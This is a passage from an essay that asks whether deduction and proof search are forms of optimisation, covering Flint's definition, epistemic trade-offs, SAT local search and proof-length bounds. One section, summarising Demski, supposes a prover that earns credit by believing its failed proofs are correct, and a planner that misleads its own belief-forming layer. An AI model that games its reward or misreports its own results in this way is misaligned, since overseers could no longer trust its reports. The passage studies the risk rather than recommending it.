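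A defender of the rule-following view can accept all this and reply that the constraints alone determine which lists are deductions, without ranking any of them. The objective function only adds a preference for short lists.

Another objection is that even an optimiser must carry out some steps just by following a rule. It has to check whether a candidate meets the constraints, and then compare two numbers. If each check were a further optimisation problem, with its own constraints to check, the optimiser could never begin. Lewis Carroll's puzzle about a reasoner who treats a rule of inference as one more premise leads to a similar regress.

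Each step of an inference does follow a rule, but so does each step of every optimiser that runs on a computer. Flint's program for the square root of two replaces its estimate x with x minus 0.001 times the slope, without evaluating any alternative. It follows this rule as strictly as a reasoner applying modus ponens, yet it is a standard example of optimisation. Inspecting the steps of a process one at a time therefore can't show whether it optimises.

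### Changing a line in the middle

Flint's definition applies to the whole process and doesn't need degrees, because a state is either in the target set or outside it. A review published with *The ground of optimization* treats this as a shortcoming, since agents usually have better and worse outcomes, not just good and bad ones. But it suits deduction, where a reasoner either has a proof or doesn't. Flint's criterion is whether the process still reaches its target after a disturbance.

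Suppose someone overwrites the square-root program's estimate with 1.6. The slope there is 3.584, so the next estimate is about 1.5964, which is already closer to the answer. Near the answer, each step removes about 1.6% of the remaining error. Now compare a short derivation:

1. 3x + 5 = 20 (premise)
2. 3x = 15 (subtracting 5 from both sides)
3. x = 5 (dividing both sides by 3)

If someone changes line 2 to 3x = 18 before the reasoner writes line 3, the reasoner will get x = 6. The division is correct, and further correct steps don't tend to bring x back to 5. Similarly, in Flint's example, a slight push puts a satellite into a slightly different orbit, where it stays. An altered line that contradicts a premise can do more damage, because it lets the reasoner derive anything. Some changes do no harm, for instance when no later line depends on the altered one, but the derivation has then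 avoided the change without correcting it.

The reply to this view is that people don't reason like this. A mathematician who gets x = 6 will probably put 6 back into the first equation, find that it gives 23 instead of 20, and look for the mistake. Flint mentions a friend who is startled by a noise while doing mathematics homework and still finishes it. In another example from Flint, somebody removes walls from a half-built house at night, and the builders replace them the next day.

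One could build a prover that recovers in the same way. Before accepting a final line, it would return to the premises, test each later line against the rules and replace any that failed with a correctly derived line. It would end with x = 5 whatever anyone wrote in lines 2 and 3. The prover in the bus example missed a contradiction after losing two clauses, and it would have found that contradiction if it had compared its old clauses again.

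Rechecking doesn't help if someone changes the premise to 3x + 5 = 23, because the prover will then accept 3x = 18 and x = 6. But the square-root program has the same weakness, since replacing the 2 in its objective function with a 3 makes it compute the square root of three. Flint expects optimising systems to withstand some disturbances but not others. A robot that carries a vase to a certain spot can still deliver it if someone moves the vase, but a tiny change to the robot's memory may disable it or send it somewhere else. Flint calls a system retargetable if such a tiny change leaves it just as good at reaching a different target. A prover that rechecks its work is highly retargetable, because changing one character in a premise can give it a new answer to converge on.

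Someone who thinks that inference is rule-following can say that the recovery comes from the rechecking and not from the inferences, since a step such as subtracting 5 from both sides doesn't correct any errors. Flint discusses a similar question about parts and wholes. Daniel Filan had asked, as a puzzle for Yudkowsky's definition, whether the liver is an optimiser that aims at wealth, since a person without one can't earn money. Flint answers that the person and the economy together are an optimising system, and that we shouldn't expect an answer to whether the liver is one.

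By that standard, a careful mathematician with a pencil is an optimising system, but a derivation on its own isn't. Asking whether the mathematician's inferences are the part that optimises would be as misguided as the question about the liver. So the disturbance test shows that following the rules isn't enough for optimisation, but it leaves open whether a reasoner who follows them is optimising.

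### Simplifying until no rule applies

Some deductions need neither a search nor a check, such as simplifying an expression with the rule that x + 0 becomes x for any x. Replacing parts of an expression by such rules is called rewriting, and an expression is in normal form when no rule applies to it. A program can simplify the left bracket of (a + 0) + (b + 0) to get a + (b + 0), and then the right bracket to get a + b. It gets the same result if it starts with the right bracket. Each step replaces something with its equal, so the steps amount to a proof that (a + 0) + (b + 0) = a + b.

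The term has seven letters, digits and plus signs at first, then five, then three. Its size falls at every step, and since it can't go on falling forever, the program must stop. This resembles the square-root program reducing (x² − 2)², except that the rewriting program never calculates the term's size. It finds a pattern and replaces it, without trying out alternatives to see which is smaller. Only someone who wants to prove that the program will stop needs to consider size.

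Simplification also doesn't always make terms smaller. The rule that x × (y + z) becomes x × y + x × z turns a term of size five into one of size seven. To prove that rewriting by this rule stops, one needs a measure other than size. One such measure gives every letter the value 2, multiplies the values of the two parts of a product, and adds the values of the two parts of a sum, plus 1. Then a × (b + c) has the value 2 × 5 = 10 and a × b + a × c has the value 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, so the value falls even though the term grows.

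Any deterministic program that is certain to stop has a measure that falls at each step, which is the number of steps remaining. This is true even of a program that prints payslips, so a falling measure shows that a process will end but not that it is optimising.

Rewriting does meet the textbook definition of optimisation. The feasible set contains the four terms reachable from (a + 0) + (b + 0) by applying the rule zero or more times, and a + b is the smallest of them. But the definition is easy to meet. The payslip program also meets it if the candidates are its successive states and the objective function is the number of remaining steps.

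On Yudkowsky's measure, reaching the best of four equally likely terms counts as 2 bits of optimisation. If we count only the terms at which the program could have stopped, there is just one, so reaching it counts as 0 bits.

In Demski's terms, rewriting isn't selection, because the program never compares candidates. It resembles control in that each step depends on the current term. But unlike a thermostat, which compares the temperature with a setting, the program has no representation of a target and doesn't measure its distance from one.

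Under Flint's definition, the answer depends on the target. The program will remove an extra "+ 0" inserted anywhere in the term and still reach a + b, but if someone changes a to c, it will end with c + b. That is a failure if the only target is a + b. If any term in normal form will do, the program succeeds after every disturbance that leaves it with a term to work on. Flint allows for such broad targets. A tree that loses some branches grows into a different shape but still reaches its full size.

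The review of Flint's essay points out that the clause about disturbances adds nothing to the definition, because a system that tends towards its target from everywhere in a basin will still do so after a disturbance that leaves it in the basin. Whether a system counts as an optimiser then depends on which basin and target one picks, and the rule that x + 0 becomes x gives no reason to prefer any particular basin or target.

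### Trading one belief for ten

Proponents of the rule-following view have a different objection to the idea that mathematical belief aims at accuracy. If accuracy were the aim, reasoners ought to accept any trade-off that reduces their total error, but the rules of inference forbid some of these trade-offs.

In a hypothetical case, a sponsor has proofs of ten true statements and shows them only to people who sincerely believe that 91 is prime. A mathematician knows that 91 is 7 × 13 and gives each of the ten statements a credence of 0.5. Under the Brier score, fully believing that 91 is prime would add 1 to her penalty. Seeing the proofs would reduce her penalty on each statement from 0.25 to zero, a total reduction of 2.5. Accepting the offer would therefore lower her total penalty by 1.5, even though she has no grounds for believing that 91 is prime.

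Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, discusses an example that goes back to Roderick Firth. A scientist who has concluded that God doesn't exist wants a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers. The scientist is too bad a liar to fool its review board. The grant would pay for research that would lead to many true beliefs. Berker expects most people to agree that the scientist still wouldn't be justified in believing in God.

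Berker argues against what he calls epistemic teleology, the idea that what one ought to believe depends on what promotes certain goals, usually having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. Critics of utilitarianism say that it ignores the separateness of persons when it requires one person to suffer for the benefit of others. Berker argues that epistemic teleology likewise ignores the separateness of propositions. He thinks nearly everyone accepts some trade-offs between people in ethics, but he holds that whether a belief is justified never depends on what it does for the truth of one's other beliefs.

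Berker imagines someone who, whenever they consider whether a number is prime, concludes that it isn't. Up to a million, this policy gives the right answer about 92% of the time, and the success rate approaches 100% as the numbers grow, because primes become rarer. If reliable methods produce justified beliefs, this person is justified in believing that 7 isn't prime. An accuracy theorist may object that trial division is more reliable. Berker foresees this kind of objection and stipulates that the person has no better method available. This protects the example but makes it less like mathematics as people practise it.

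Another case involves three equally plausible statements, exactly one of which is false. Someone who can't tell which one is false keeps believing all three. This yields two true beliefs for one false one, so believing all three seems justified on a theory that counts true and false beliefs equally. But the accuracy theorist has a good answer here, because full belief in all three gives a Brier score of 1, where lower is better. A credence of ⅔ in each gives ⅑ + ⅑ + 4⁄9, or about 0.67, whichever statement is false. The result is similar for longer lists with one false member.

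Because the Brier score is proper for each statement separately, a reasoner cannot give up accuracy about one statement to gain accuracy about another unless their credence in the first affects whether the second is true or what they can find out about it. Mathematical truths hardly ever depend on what anyone believes, so for mathematicians the danger comes from offers like the sponsor's.

### Greaves's garden and the replies

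Hilary Greaves devised a case in 2013 that does have such a connection. Joyce and Weatherson (2019) describe it in *Accuracy and the Imps*. Emily is walking in a garden and sees a child in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is q, each of the ten will come out to play with a chance of 1 − q/2. If her credence is 1, each has an even chance of coming out, so her best credence for each is 0.5. If her credence is 0, despite what she sees, all ten will certainly come out, and she can be certain of it. Her total penalty will then be 1 instead of 2.5, or 0.09 instead of 0.23 averaged over the eleven statements.

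Joyce and Weatherson accept the arithmetic but say eleven statements are too few. Someone who is certain that the first child is absent and the second is present must also be certain of their conjunction, which is false. They think a fair accounting must include every statement one can build from the original eleven with "and", "or" and "not".

Eleven yes-or-no facts allow 2,048 possible situations, and each compound statement is true in some set of them. If Emily takes the bribe, she is certain that only the ten children from the summerhouse are there, when all eleven are. She is right about any compound statement that holds in both of these situations or in neither, and completely wrong about any that holds in just one. Half of all compound statements hold in just one, so her average Brier score, a measure of inaccuracy, is 0.5. If she refuses the bribe and believes her eyes, her average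 is slightly under 0.25, and it stays below 0.25 however many children are added. Joyce and Weatherson prove that refusing is also better under other proper scoring rules that meet a few weak conditions.

If the mathematician treats her ten statements as independent, the same calculation implies that she should not believe that 91 is prime. But it's doubtful whether this is the right reason. The belief seems wrong because 91 is 7 × 13, and there are about 10⁶¹⁶ compound statements, nearly all of them too long for anyone to read.

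Joyce and Weatherson don't claim to have ruled out every bribe. Suppose someone correctly gives one statement a credence of 0.9 and another 0.5. If she raises the 0.9 to 0.91, the second statement will certainly be true, and she will know it. By the simple count, this adds 0.0001 to the expected penalty on the first statement and removes 0.25 from that on the second. They concede that the trade would make her more accurate, though they doubt whether anyone could carry it out, and they find the intuition against it weaker than in Greaves's case.

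They also question whether accuracy theorists should care about the effects of beliefs at all. They defend the rule of having the credences that best track the truth right now. This rule allows one credence to become less accurate if that makes the whole set more accurate at that moment, but it doesn't recommend a false belief today for the sake of knowledge next year. It therefore rules out the trade-offs in the examples of the scientist's grant and the sponsor's proofs.

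Berker had objected that this restriction to the present looks like a device for escaping counterexamples, and that it fits badly with the fact that deliberation takes time. The second objection is serious for mathematics. A person who begins a proof that will take a month doesn't become more accurate by beginning it, so if only present accuracy matters, the objective gives them no reason to start.

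Berker also describes trades in which the gain and the loss come at the same moment. A man picks petals off a daisy to decide whether a woman loves him, and concludes that she does. He is extraordinarily good at introspection, so as he forms this belief he also forms many true beliefs about having formed it, and true beliefs about those. Measured by the number of true beliefs he forms, he does very well.

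Joyce and Weatherson argue that the separateness of propositions proves too much. Suppose a forecaster, Bojan, gives a credence of 0.4 to rain next week and 0.4 to no rain. Whether or not it rains, one credence is off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, for an average Brier score of 0.26. Raising both to 0.5 would guarantee a better score of 0.25. The change makes one credence less accurate, so on Berker's principle Bojan could refuse to make it, and Joyce and Weatherson think he would be wrong to. Berker could answer that Bojan's credences should add up to 1 simply because rain and no rain exhaust the possibilities, which is a rule about how beliefs must fit together and needs no support from a score.

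*Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* describes a position between the two, which holds that people ought to believe what fits their evidence because this gives them the best chance of reaching the truth. On this view, the goal of reaching the truth explains why the rules are worth having, but a reasoner can follow the rules without consulting that goal.

### Keeping goals away from beliefs

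Demski reached a similar division by studying learning machines. *The Credit Assignment Problem* is about how a system can use feedback, such as money or a reward signal, to improve its strategy. Demski had described a predictor as if it asked itself how to maximise its accuracy. A commenter replied that this makes the predictor sound too much like an agent. An ordinary program that predicts the next item in a sequence carries out a fixed procedure that happens to make it more accurate. It doesn't search through the beliefs it might adopt for the one with the best payoff.

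Demski agreed that he had over-dramatised. He pictured an agent on top of machinery that isn't an agent. The machinery optimises in a broad sense, because it follows a gradient towards accurate predictions, but it never plans ahead. Such a predictor can't accept Greaves's bribe, because no step in its procedure evaluates how a belief will affect what the children do.

Demski also had a practical reason for wanting the machinery to stay like this. An agent that could set its beliefs to suit its goals could decide to believe it was succeeding. If a prover of this kind earned credit for every proof it believed correct, the easiest way to earn more would be to believe its failed attempts were correct, and it would then learn to repeat them. He therefore thought the part of the system that forms beliefs needs protection from the rest.

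Others in the discussion weren't sure that such protection would last. One worry was that an agent that needs a protected layer might not choose to preserve it when designing a successor. A more hopeful suggestion was that the part that forms beliefs may be able to detect what the planning part is doing. In theory, a planner that relies on a logical inductor can't reliably mislead it, provided that nobody tampers with the hardware or the inputs, because the inductor would learn to predict the planner's attempts and correct for them.

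The commenter also wondered whether Demski wanted a reasoner that searches through possible steps of reasoning as an agent searches through possible actions, and said that people already think of difficult abstract reasoning in roughly this way. Demski replied that highly capable agents probably need this ability, and that the difficulty is allowing it without letting their goals bias what they learn. He guessed that people get by with a messy compromise, in which their wishes distort their beliefs only so far, since nobody can fully choose what to believe. A mathematician can decide to work on a lemma because she needs it for a theorem, but she can't decide to believe it once she has found a counterexample.

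## Whether distance from a proof can be measured

Most optimisers improve a candidate a little at a time, which works only if some failures are better than others. For Flint's square-root program, 1.5 is a better wrong answer than 1.6, and the slope at either point shows which direction to move in. An unfinished proof doesn't establish its conclusion, so by that standard all unfinished proofs fail equally. Yet mathematicians often say they are close to a proof. If a reasoner can calculate this closeness during the search, proof search can proceed much like other optimisation.

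### Four clauses and a flat penalty

These four clauses can't all be true:

1. p or q
2. p or not q
3. not p or q
4. not p or not q

Under the penalty described earlier, which adds one point for each broken clause, every assignment gets exactly one point:

| Assignment | Broken clause |
|---|---|
| p true, q true | not p or not q |
| p true, q false | not p or q |
| p false, q true | p or not q |
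| p false, q false | p or q |

Changing p or q only exchanges one broken clause for another. Values between true and false don't help either. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the penalty is

(1 − p)(1 − q) + (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) + pq = 1

for all values of p and q, so the slope is zero everywhere.

Resolution nevertheless refutes the set in three steps. Clauses 1 and 2 give p, clauses 3 and 4 give "not p", and these two give the empty clause. The penalty at any one assignment contains no hint of this short proof. (Multiplying out the formula does prove that the penalty is never zero. But this is a piece of algebra about all assignments at once, and a program that compares one assignment with its neighbours doesn't do it.)

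Writing the clauses as linear inequalities makes the contradiction even harder to see:

p + q ≥ 1, p − q ≥ 0, q − p ≥ 0 and p + q ≤ 1.

Setting p = q = ½ satisfies all four inequalities, so a linear program that minimises the shortfall would report zero, as it would for a satisfiable set. Adding the first two inequalities gives p ≥ ½, which we can round up to p ≥ 1 because p must be a whole number. But adding the other two gives p ≤ ½, so there is now no solution even in fractions, and the smallest possible shortfall rises from 0 to ¼. The shortfall becomes positive only after the rounding step, which is the step that a reasoner needed help to find.

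Some penalties vary between assignments. In the bus example with q denied, a search can reduce the penalty from 2 to 1 but no further. The penalty measures how far an assignment is from satisfying the clauses, and when no assignment satisfies them, reducing it doesn't bring a refutation any closer.

These two distances can be very different. A Pythagorean triple consists of three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek used a satisfiability solver to find out how far one can colour the whole numbers red or blue without giving all three members of any triple the same colour. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) describes the result. The solver found such a colouring for the numbers up to 7,824 and proved that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof needed more than four years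 of processor time and takes up over 200 terabytes.

Suppose 7,825 is added to the successful colouring. Only seven triples in this range contain 7,825, so the better of the two colours leaves at most three of them all red or all blue. The new colouring's penalty is therefore within three points of success, although the proof that success is impossible is one of the largest ever produced.

### Local search for solutions

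Where a satisfying assignment exists, the penalty can be an excellent guide. GSAT, a program that Selman and others published in 1992, starts with a random assignment and changes one truth value at a time. Each time, it makes the change that leaves the most clauses satisfied, choosing at random between ties. According to *An Empirical Analysis of Search in GSAT*, it does this even when the best change leaves the number of satisfied clauses the same or reduces it. This is local search, in which a program keeps one candidate and repeatedly moves to a neighbouring one.

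Selman and Kautz's *An Empirical Study of Greedy Local Search for Satisfiability Testing* reported that GSAT could solve hard random problems about ten times as large as systematic methods could. Kautz and Selman's *Ten Challenges Redux* (2003) gave figures for random problems with three-part clauses, at the point where they go from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. WalkSAT, a successor to GSAT, found solutions to problems with about 100,000 variables in about two hours. Survey propagation, which uses methods from statistical physics, solved problems with a million variables in the same time. But when a random problem had no solution, the best systematic program took about 25 days to prove this for only 700 variables. Kautz and Selman concluded that the gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems had grown.

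Ordinary local search can't close this gap. Given the four clauses, GSAT always satisfies three of them. It keeps making changes until it reaches its limit, then reports that it found no satisfying assignment, which doesn't prove that none exists.

In 1997 Selman, Kautz and McAllester published ten challenges for the field, one of which was to design a practical local search method for proving unsatisfiability. In 2003 Kautz and Selman said that challenge was still wide open.

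### Attempts to refute by local search

To meet the challenge, a program has to search among proofs or partial proofs instead of assignments, so it needs a way to score them. Prestwich and Lynce tried two approaches in *Local search for unsatisfiability* (2006). One was to write a second set of clauses whose satisfying assignments describe refutations of the first set, and apply standard local search to the second set. The penalty is then the number of faults in a supposed proof.

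But the number of faults is a poor measure of distance. If someone writes down the four clauses and then the empty clause, the only fault is that the last line doesn't follow from any two earlier ones. The same can be done with any set of clauses, including a satisfiable one. So a supposed refutation with one fault may need only one correction, or there may be no correct refutation to find.

The other approach was a program called RANGER, which *On Improving Local Search for Unsatisfiability* (Pereira, Lynce and Prestwich, 2009) describes. RANGER holds a fixed number of clauses in memory. At each step it either swaps one of them for a clause from the original problem or resolves two chosen at random. In its greedy moves, it replaces the longer of the two parent clauses with the new clause, provided the new clause is no longer than the one it replaces. With suitable settings RANGER eventually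 refutes any unsatisfiable set of clauses, and for n variables it needs to hold only n + 1 clauses at once, but there is no guarantee about how long this takes.

Here the measure of distance is the length of a clause. It works well for the four clauses, since the refutation goes from clauses with two parts to clauses with one and then none. Other refutations have to pass through long clauses before they reach short ones, and preferring short clauses can make these refutations harder to find.

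In *GUNSAT* (2007), Audemard and Simon proposed a more elaborate score, which approximates how many assignments the clauses exclude. With n variables, a clause with k parts excludes 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ assignments, so short clauses count for more. GUNSAT divides each clause's weight among the pairs of parts in it, and uses each pair's total across the clauses to decide which clauses to combine.

An exact count of the excluded assignments can't measure progress towards a refutation, because an unsatisfiable set of clauses excludes every assignment from the start. A score can rise only by counting some assignments more than once. In the four-clause example, each clause excludes a quarter of the assignments, and the four shares add up to 1. Deriving p, "not p" and the empty clause raises this total to 1.5, then 2, then 3. But any new clause raises the total, even one that doesn't help the refutation.

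Pereira and colleagues compared the programs on small unsatisfiable problems, with ten runs per problem and a limit of 1,000 seconds. They also tested a version of RANGER with "look-ahead", which tries out truth values for a variable and works out what they force. These were the success rates on the hardest groups:

| Problems | RANGER | RANGER with look-ahead | GUNSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 variables, 320 clauses | 75% | 77.5% | 80% |
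| 200 variables, 400 clauses | 55% | 66.2% | 80% |
| 50 variables, 218 clauses, fully random | 20% | 52.5% | 59.3% |

A better score helped, but calculating it took time. When Pereira and colleagues added part of GUNSAT's scoring to RANGER, together with a technique that depends on it, the success rate on the fully random problems fell from 52.5% to 5.7%, because RANGER had less time to make its many quick moves.

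Audemard and Simon said that GUNSAT could beat the best systematic methods based on resolution. But 50 variables is very few for fully random problems, since systematic programs could handle 300 to 400 as early as 1997. Pereira and colleagues suggest that RANGER does badly on fully random problems because the refutations are almost certainly exponentially long. If so, a better measure of distance wouldn't make these problems easy.

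### What solvers do instead

Systematic solvers use failure differently. Kautz and Selman describe clause learning, in which a solver works out the reason for a dead end and records it as a new clause. Suppose the solver tries making p true in the four-clause example. Clause 3 then forces q to be true and clause 4 forces it to be false, so the solver records "not p". With p false, clauses 1 and 2 conflict in the same way. The solver has no choices left, so it has proved the set unsatisfiable. It didn't need to rank the failures, because the reason for each dead end ruled out a whole group of assignments.

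Later work combined local search with clause learning. *Integrating Conflict Driven Clause Learning to Local Search* (Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, 2009) introduced SatHyS, a solver that uses local search until no neighbouring assignment is better and then starts clause learning. If the problem is unsatisfiable, SatHyS uses clause learning to look for the group of clauses responsible. Zhang, Shen and Li instead used local search over resolution steps to extract small unsatisfiable subsets, which help to explain why a larger set has no solution.

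Neural networks had a similar weakness in early experiments. According to *Graph Neural Reasoning May Fail in Certifying Boolean Unsatisfiability* (2019), networks that had learned to solve satisfiable problems were very bad at recognising unsatisfiable ones with confidence, unless a few clauses alone produced the contradiction. The paper compares such networks to GSAT and WalkSAT because those algorithms also look for a satisfying assignment.

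Local search has not replaced systematic methods for proving unsatisfiability. Dean and Naibo (2024) describe most current solvers as refinements of the Davis–Putnam algorithm, a systematic method from 1960. The original challenge was to find a practical local search method. The attempts from 2006 onwards showed that local search can produce refutations, but these programs performed poorly on problems that were easy for systematic solvers.

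### No computable bound on proof length

Satisfiability problems are finite, and so are the refutations one has to consider. Atserias and Müller (2019), in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, point out that any unsatisfiable set of clauses with n variables has a refutation of 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 lines, including premises. For the four clauses, that is seven lines. The number grows quickly with n, but it can be calculated in advance.

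In a theory that includes basic arithmetic, nobody can calculate such a number for every statement. Suppose a program could take any statement and return a number of characters such that, if the statement has a proof, it has one no longer than that. We could then decide whether any statement is provable by running the program and checking every string up to that length. If none of them was a proof, the statement would have no proof. But Dean and Naibo cite the theorem that no procedure can decide provability in any consistent theory that has a computable list of axioms and can express Robinson arithmetic, a small fragment of arithmetic.

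This argument rules out any program that always gives an answer and never underestimates the length of the shortest proof. It doesn't rule out programs that never overestimate, such as one based on Kowalski's count of the parts in a clause, or programs that are usually about right. A program can also calculate the exact length for any provable statement by checking all strings in order of length until it finds a proof, but this can't help with the search because the program only learns the length once it has found the proof.

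Even where a bound exists, it may be of no practical use. Presburger arithmetic deals with whole numbers and addition but not multiplication, and an algorithm can decide every statement in it. Dean and Naibo describe a 1974 result by Fischer and Rabin, which shows that for some constant c, any such algorithm needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some statement of each sufficiently great length n. It also shows that the shortest proofs of some true statements grow in a similar way. When cn is 5, the formula gives about four billion steps, and for a statement twice as long it gives about 10³⁰⁸. These results concern the hardest statements of each length, so other statements may still be easy.

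### Short proofs that are hard to find

A statement can also have a short proof that is hard to find, and a measure of distance would be most useful in this case. Suppose a fast program could calculate, for any set of clauses, the fewest resolution steps needed to reach the empty clause. A prover could then try every possible next step and choose one that reduced this number by 1. If the shortest refutation had 500 steps, the prover would finish after 500 such choices.

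Atserias and Müller prove that this is impossible in general unless P = NP. An algorithm automates resolution if it finds a refutation, not necessarily the shortest, of any unsatisfiable set in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of r + s, where r is the size of the set and s is the length of its shortest refutation. The prover with the perfect measure of distance would automate resolution, and Atserias and Müller show that any algorithm that does so could also be used to solve NP-complete problems quickly.

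Atserias and Müller's proof turns one satisfiability problem, F, into another, G, which roughly states that F has a resolution refutation of a certain length. If F is satisfiable, G is false and easy to refute. One takes an assignment that satisfies F and goes through the supposed refutation line by line, finding a true part in each line, until reaching the last line, the empty clause, which has no parts. If F is unsatisfiable, refuting G would mean proving that F has no refutation of the stated length, which is very hard by resolution. Atserias and Müller couldn't prove that this simple version of G is hard enough, so they use a more complicated one.

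If G has size r and F is satisfiable, the shortest refutation of G has fewer than r^c lines. If F is unsatisfiable, G has no refutation, or only ones with more than 2^(r^(1/d)) lines. The constants c and d can be as close as one likes to 1 and 2. If they were exactly 1 and 2, a set of size 10,000 would have a refutation of under 10,000 lines in the first case and none of under about 10³⁰ lines in the second. Telling these cases apart is as hard as deciding whether F is satisfiable. So if P and NP differ, no fast program can always estimate the length of the shortest refutation, even if its estimates are allowed to be wrong by an astronomical factor.

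The theorem concerns resolution and applies to methods that have to work on every set of clauses. It doesn't rule out fast methods for the problems people usually want to solve. It also allows methods that are slow in general but faster than trying everything. Atserias and Müller mention one that looks for refutations with short clauses first. For clauses of three parts, it takes on the order of n raised to a multiple of √(n log s) steps, far fewer than trying all 2ⁿ assignments when n is large and s isn't too large. For some stronger proof systems, other researchers had already shown that automation is impossible if certain codes are secure.

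Mertz and colleagues had proved a related result for resolution assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI now claims to have disproved. Atserias and Müller's main result needs only the weaker assumption that P and NP differ.

### Brute force and the results of 2025 and 2026

Dean and Naibo argue from such limits that settling open mathematical questions is inherently difficult for computers, for the same reason as for people. Computers have settled some open questions, which they attribute to brute force, meaning generating candidates and testing each one, and to the questions being of an unusually simple kind.

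One of their examples is the Robbins problem, about whether three axioms are enough to define a kind of algebra. William McCune's program solved it in the 1990s with a 13-line derivation, after eight days and about 2.6 million attempts at rewriting equations. Another is FunSearch, in which a language model wrote short programs for building sets of points with no three in a line, in a grid with three values in each direction. A separate program kept the best of these programs and gave them back to the model as examples. After about 2.5 million rounds, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. In both cases, one example that a machine could check was enough to settle the question. But Goldbach's conjecture is about every even number above 2, so no single example could prove it.

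Dean and Naibo expected automated methods to go on succeeding mainly with questions of the simpler kind. They knew of no famous open problem that a computer deserved the credit for settling. Their examples of such problems included the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI now says a model has solved. Generating and testing numbers is not enough to settle that problem, because it is about the behaviour of solutions to differential equations. Producing an algorithm is not enough to disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis either, because one also has to prove how long the algorithm takes on every input. If either of OpenAI's results holds up, Dean and Naibo were wrong about the kind of question automated methods would settle.

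Whether the newer systems use brute force depends on how broadly we define the term. AlphaProof generates steps and Lean tests them, which fits the definition. But Dean and Naibo also associate brute force with more candidates than any person could survey, and AlphaProof solved some Olympiad problems with only 300 passes through its search tree, though it had tried far more during training. Outsiders can't yet check how many candidates OpenAI's model tried for its October manuscripts.

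A broader definition would make the claim easier to defend but less informative. Dean and Naibo note that "this statement has a proof" is itself a claim that a single example, the proof, can establish. On that reading, any program that finds and checks proofs is doing a brute-force search, however well it chooses what to try.

The new results cast doubt on Dean and Naibo's premise that the difficulty of deciding every statement is a fair measure of the difficulty of the questions mathematicians ask. Dean and Naibo acknowledge that the questions people find interesting may be easier than the general case, and that nobody has a systematic account of how hard such questions are. The theorems they rely on are unaffected, since no list of solved problems can show that an algorithm works for every problem.

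### Estimating the steps that remain

Proof search can still count as optimisation despite all these limits. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is a standard optimisation problem even though it is NP-hard, and the textbook definition doesn't require the objective function to have a useful slope. But in this sense "optimisation" describes only the task. If the objective function is completely flat, a program can do no better than try one candidate after another, and calling this optimisation doesn't help it choose which to try next.

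A more substantial reply is that programs can learn to estimate how much of a proof remains. George, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LeanProgress*, tested how accurate such estimates are. They ran an existing prover, ReProver, on a large collection of Lean theorems and kept the shortest proof it found for each. Every state in these proofs then had a known number of steps still to go. Most of the proofs were very short, with an average of about 2.5 steps, so George and colleagues discarded nearly all of those with five steps or fewer. They trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters to predict the number of remaining steps, and tested it on 8,820 states from other theorems:

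| Length of proof | Exactly right | Average error in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 steps | 78.5% | 1.12 |
| 6–10 steps | 62.1% | 2.95 |
| 11–15 steps | 69.8% | 4.15 |
| 16–20 steps | 75.4% | 2.85 |
| 21 steps or more | 78.2% | 5.05 |
| All | 75.8% | 3.15 |

Getting three-quarters of the predictions exactly right is impressive, but some of the others are very bad. Correct predictions add nothing to the average error, so the remaining 24.2% must be wrong by about 13 steps on average. For proofs of at most five steps, the wrong predictions are off by about five steps.

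The model reached these figures when it was given both the current state and the steps already taken. With only the current state, its accuracy fell to 62.5% and its average error rose to about five steps. Yet the shortest way to finish a proof depends only on what is left to prove. Earlier steps probably help because they reveal which approach ReProver was following, so the model is partly predicting how ReProver usually proceeds.

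The number also depends on what counts as a step. Lean lets a user supply a complete proof as a single tactic, so in principle every theorem is one step from being proved. An estimate of four remaining steps is informative only for a prover whose steps are about the usual size.

George and colleagues then used the estimates to guide a search. ReProver normally continues from the state reached by the tactics that its language model gives the highest probability. The new score was a weighted average of the logarithm of this probability and the estimated progress. Suppose that states A and B have log-probabilities of −1.3 and −1.2, and that the estimates are 4 more steps from A and 12 from B. If the largest number of steps is 20, the progress terms are −0.4 and −1.2. The prover would continue from B on probability alone. With a weight of 0.2 on progress, A scores −1.12 and B scores −1.2, so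 the prover continues from A.

On a test set from Lean's main library, different weights gave these results:

| Weight on estimated progress | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.4% |
| 0.2 | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% |
| 1 | 18.5% |

The estimates therefore help in practice. With a weight of 0.2, the prover did slightly better sampling 8 tactics at a time (42.9%) than it had with 32 and no estimates. Replacing the predictor with a more accurate one, based on a different language model, raised the share of theorems proved from 45.2% to 46.4%.

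But a prover that followed the estimates alone proved fewer than half as many theorems as one that ignored them. The estimates were probably less reliable during a search than in the accuracy test, because both the test and the training used only states from successful proofs. A search also reaches many states from which the prover will never finish, some of them because the remaining goal is false. No number of steps is correct for a false goal, but the model was never trained on one and would still predict a number. If the number is small, a prover that relies on it will keep returning to a goal that it can't prove.

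## Measuring optimisation when the result could not have been otherwise

Even if nobody can tell how close a prover is to finishing, one can ask how much it has achieved once it finishes. Yudkowsky's optimisation power seems suited to measuring this, because it depends only on the outcome and on what would probably have happened anyway. But a theorem would have been true and had a proof whether or not anyone looked for one.

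### The argument for zero bits

Logic determines whether a statement has a proof, so a logically omniscient observer, who believes everything that follows from the axioms, gives every theorem probability 1. Optimisation power is minus the logarithm of the default probability, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Proving a theorem therefore scores 0 bits under this observer's probabilities, whether the theorem is "12 is even" or one that took mathematicians three centuries to prove.

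This argument is a reconstruction. The closest published discussion is in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which concern optimisers in general. A sceptic, whom another commenter calls Garrett, wrote, "If you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimizer." He found it odd that learning how an agent works should make its results less optimised, or that an algorithm should stop being an optimiser because its programmer knows where it will end up.

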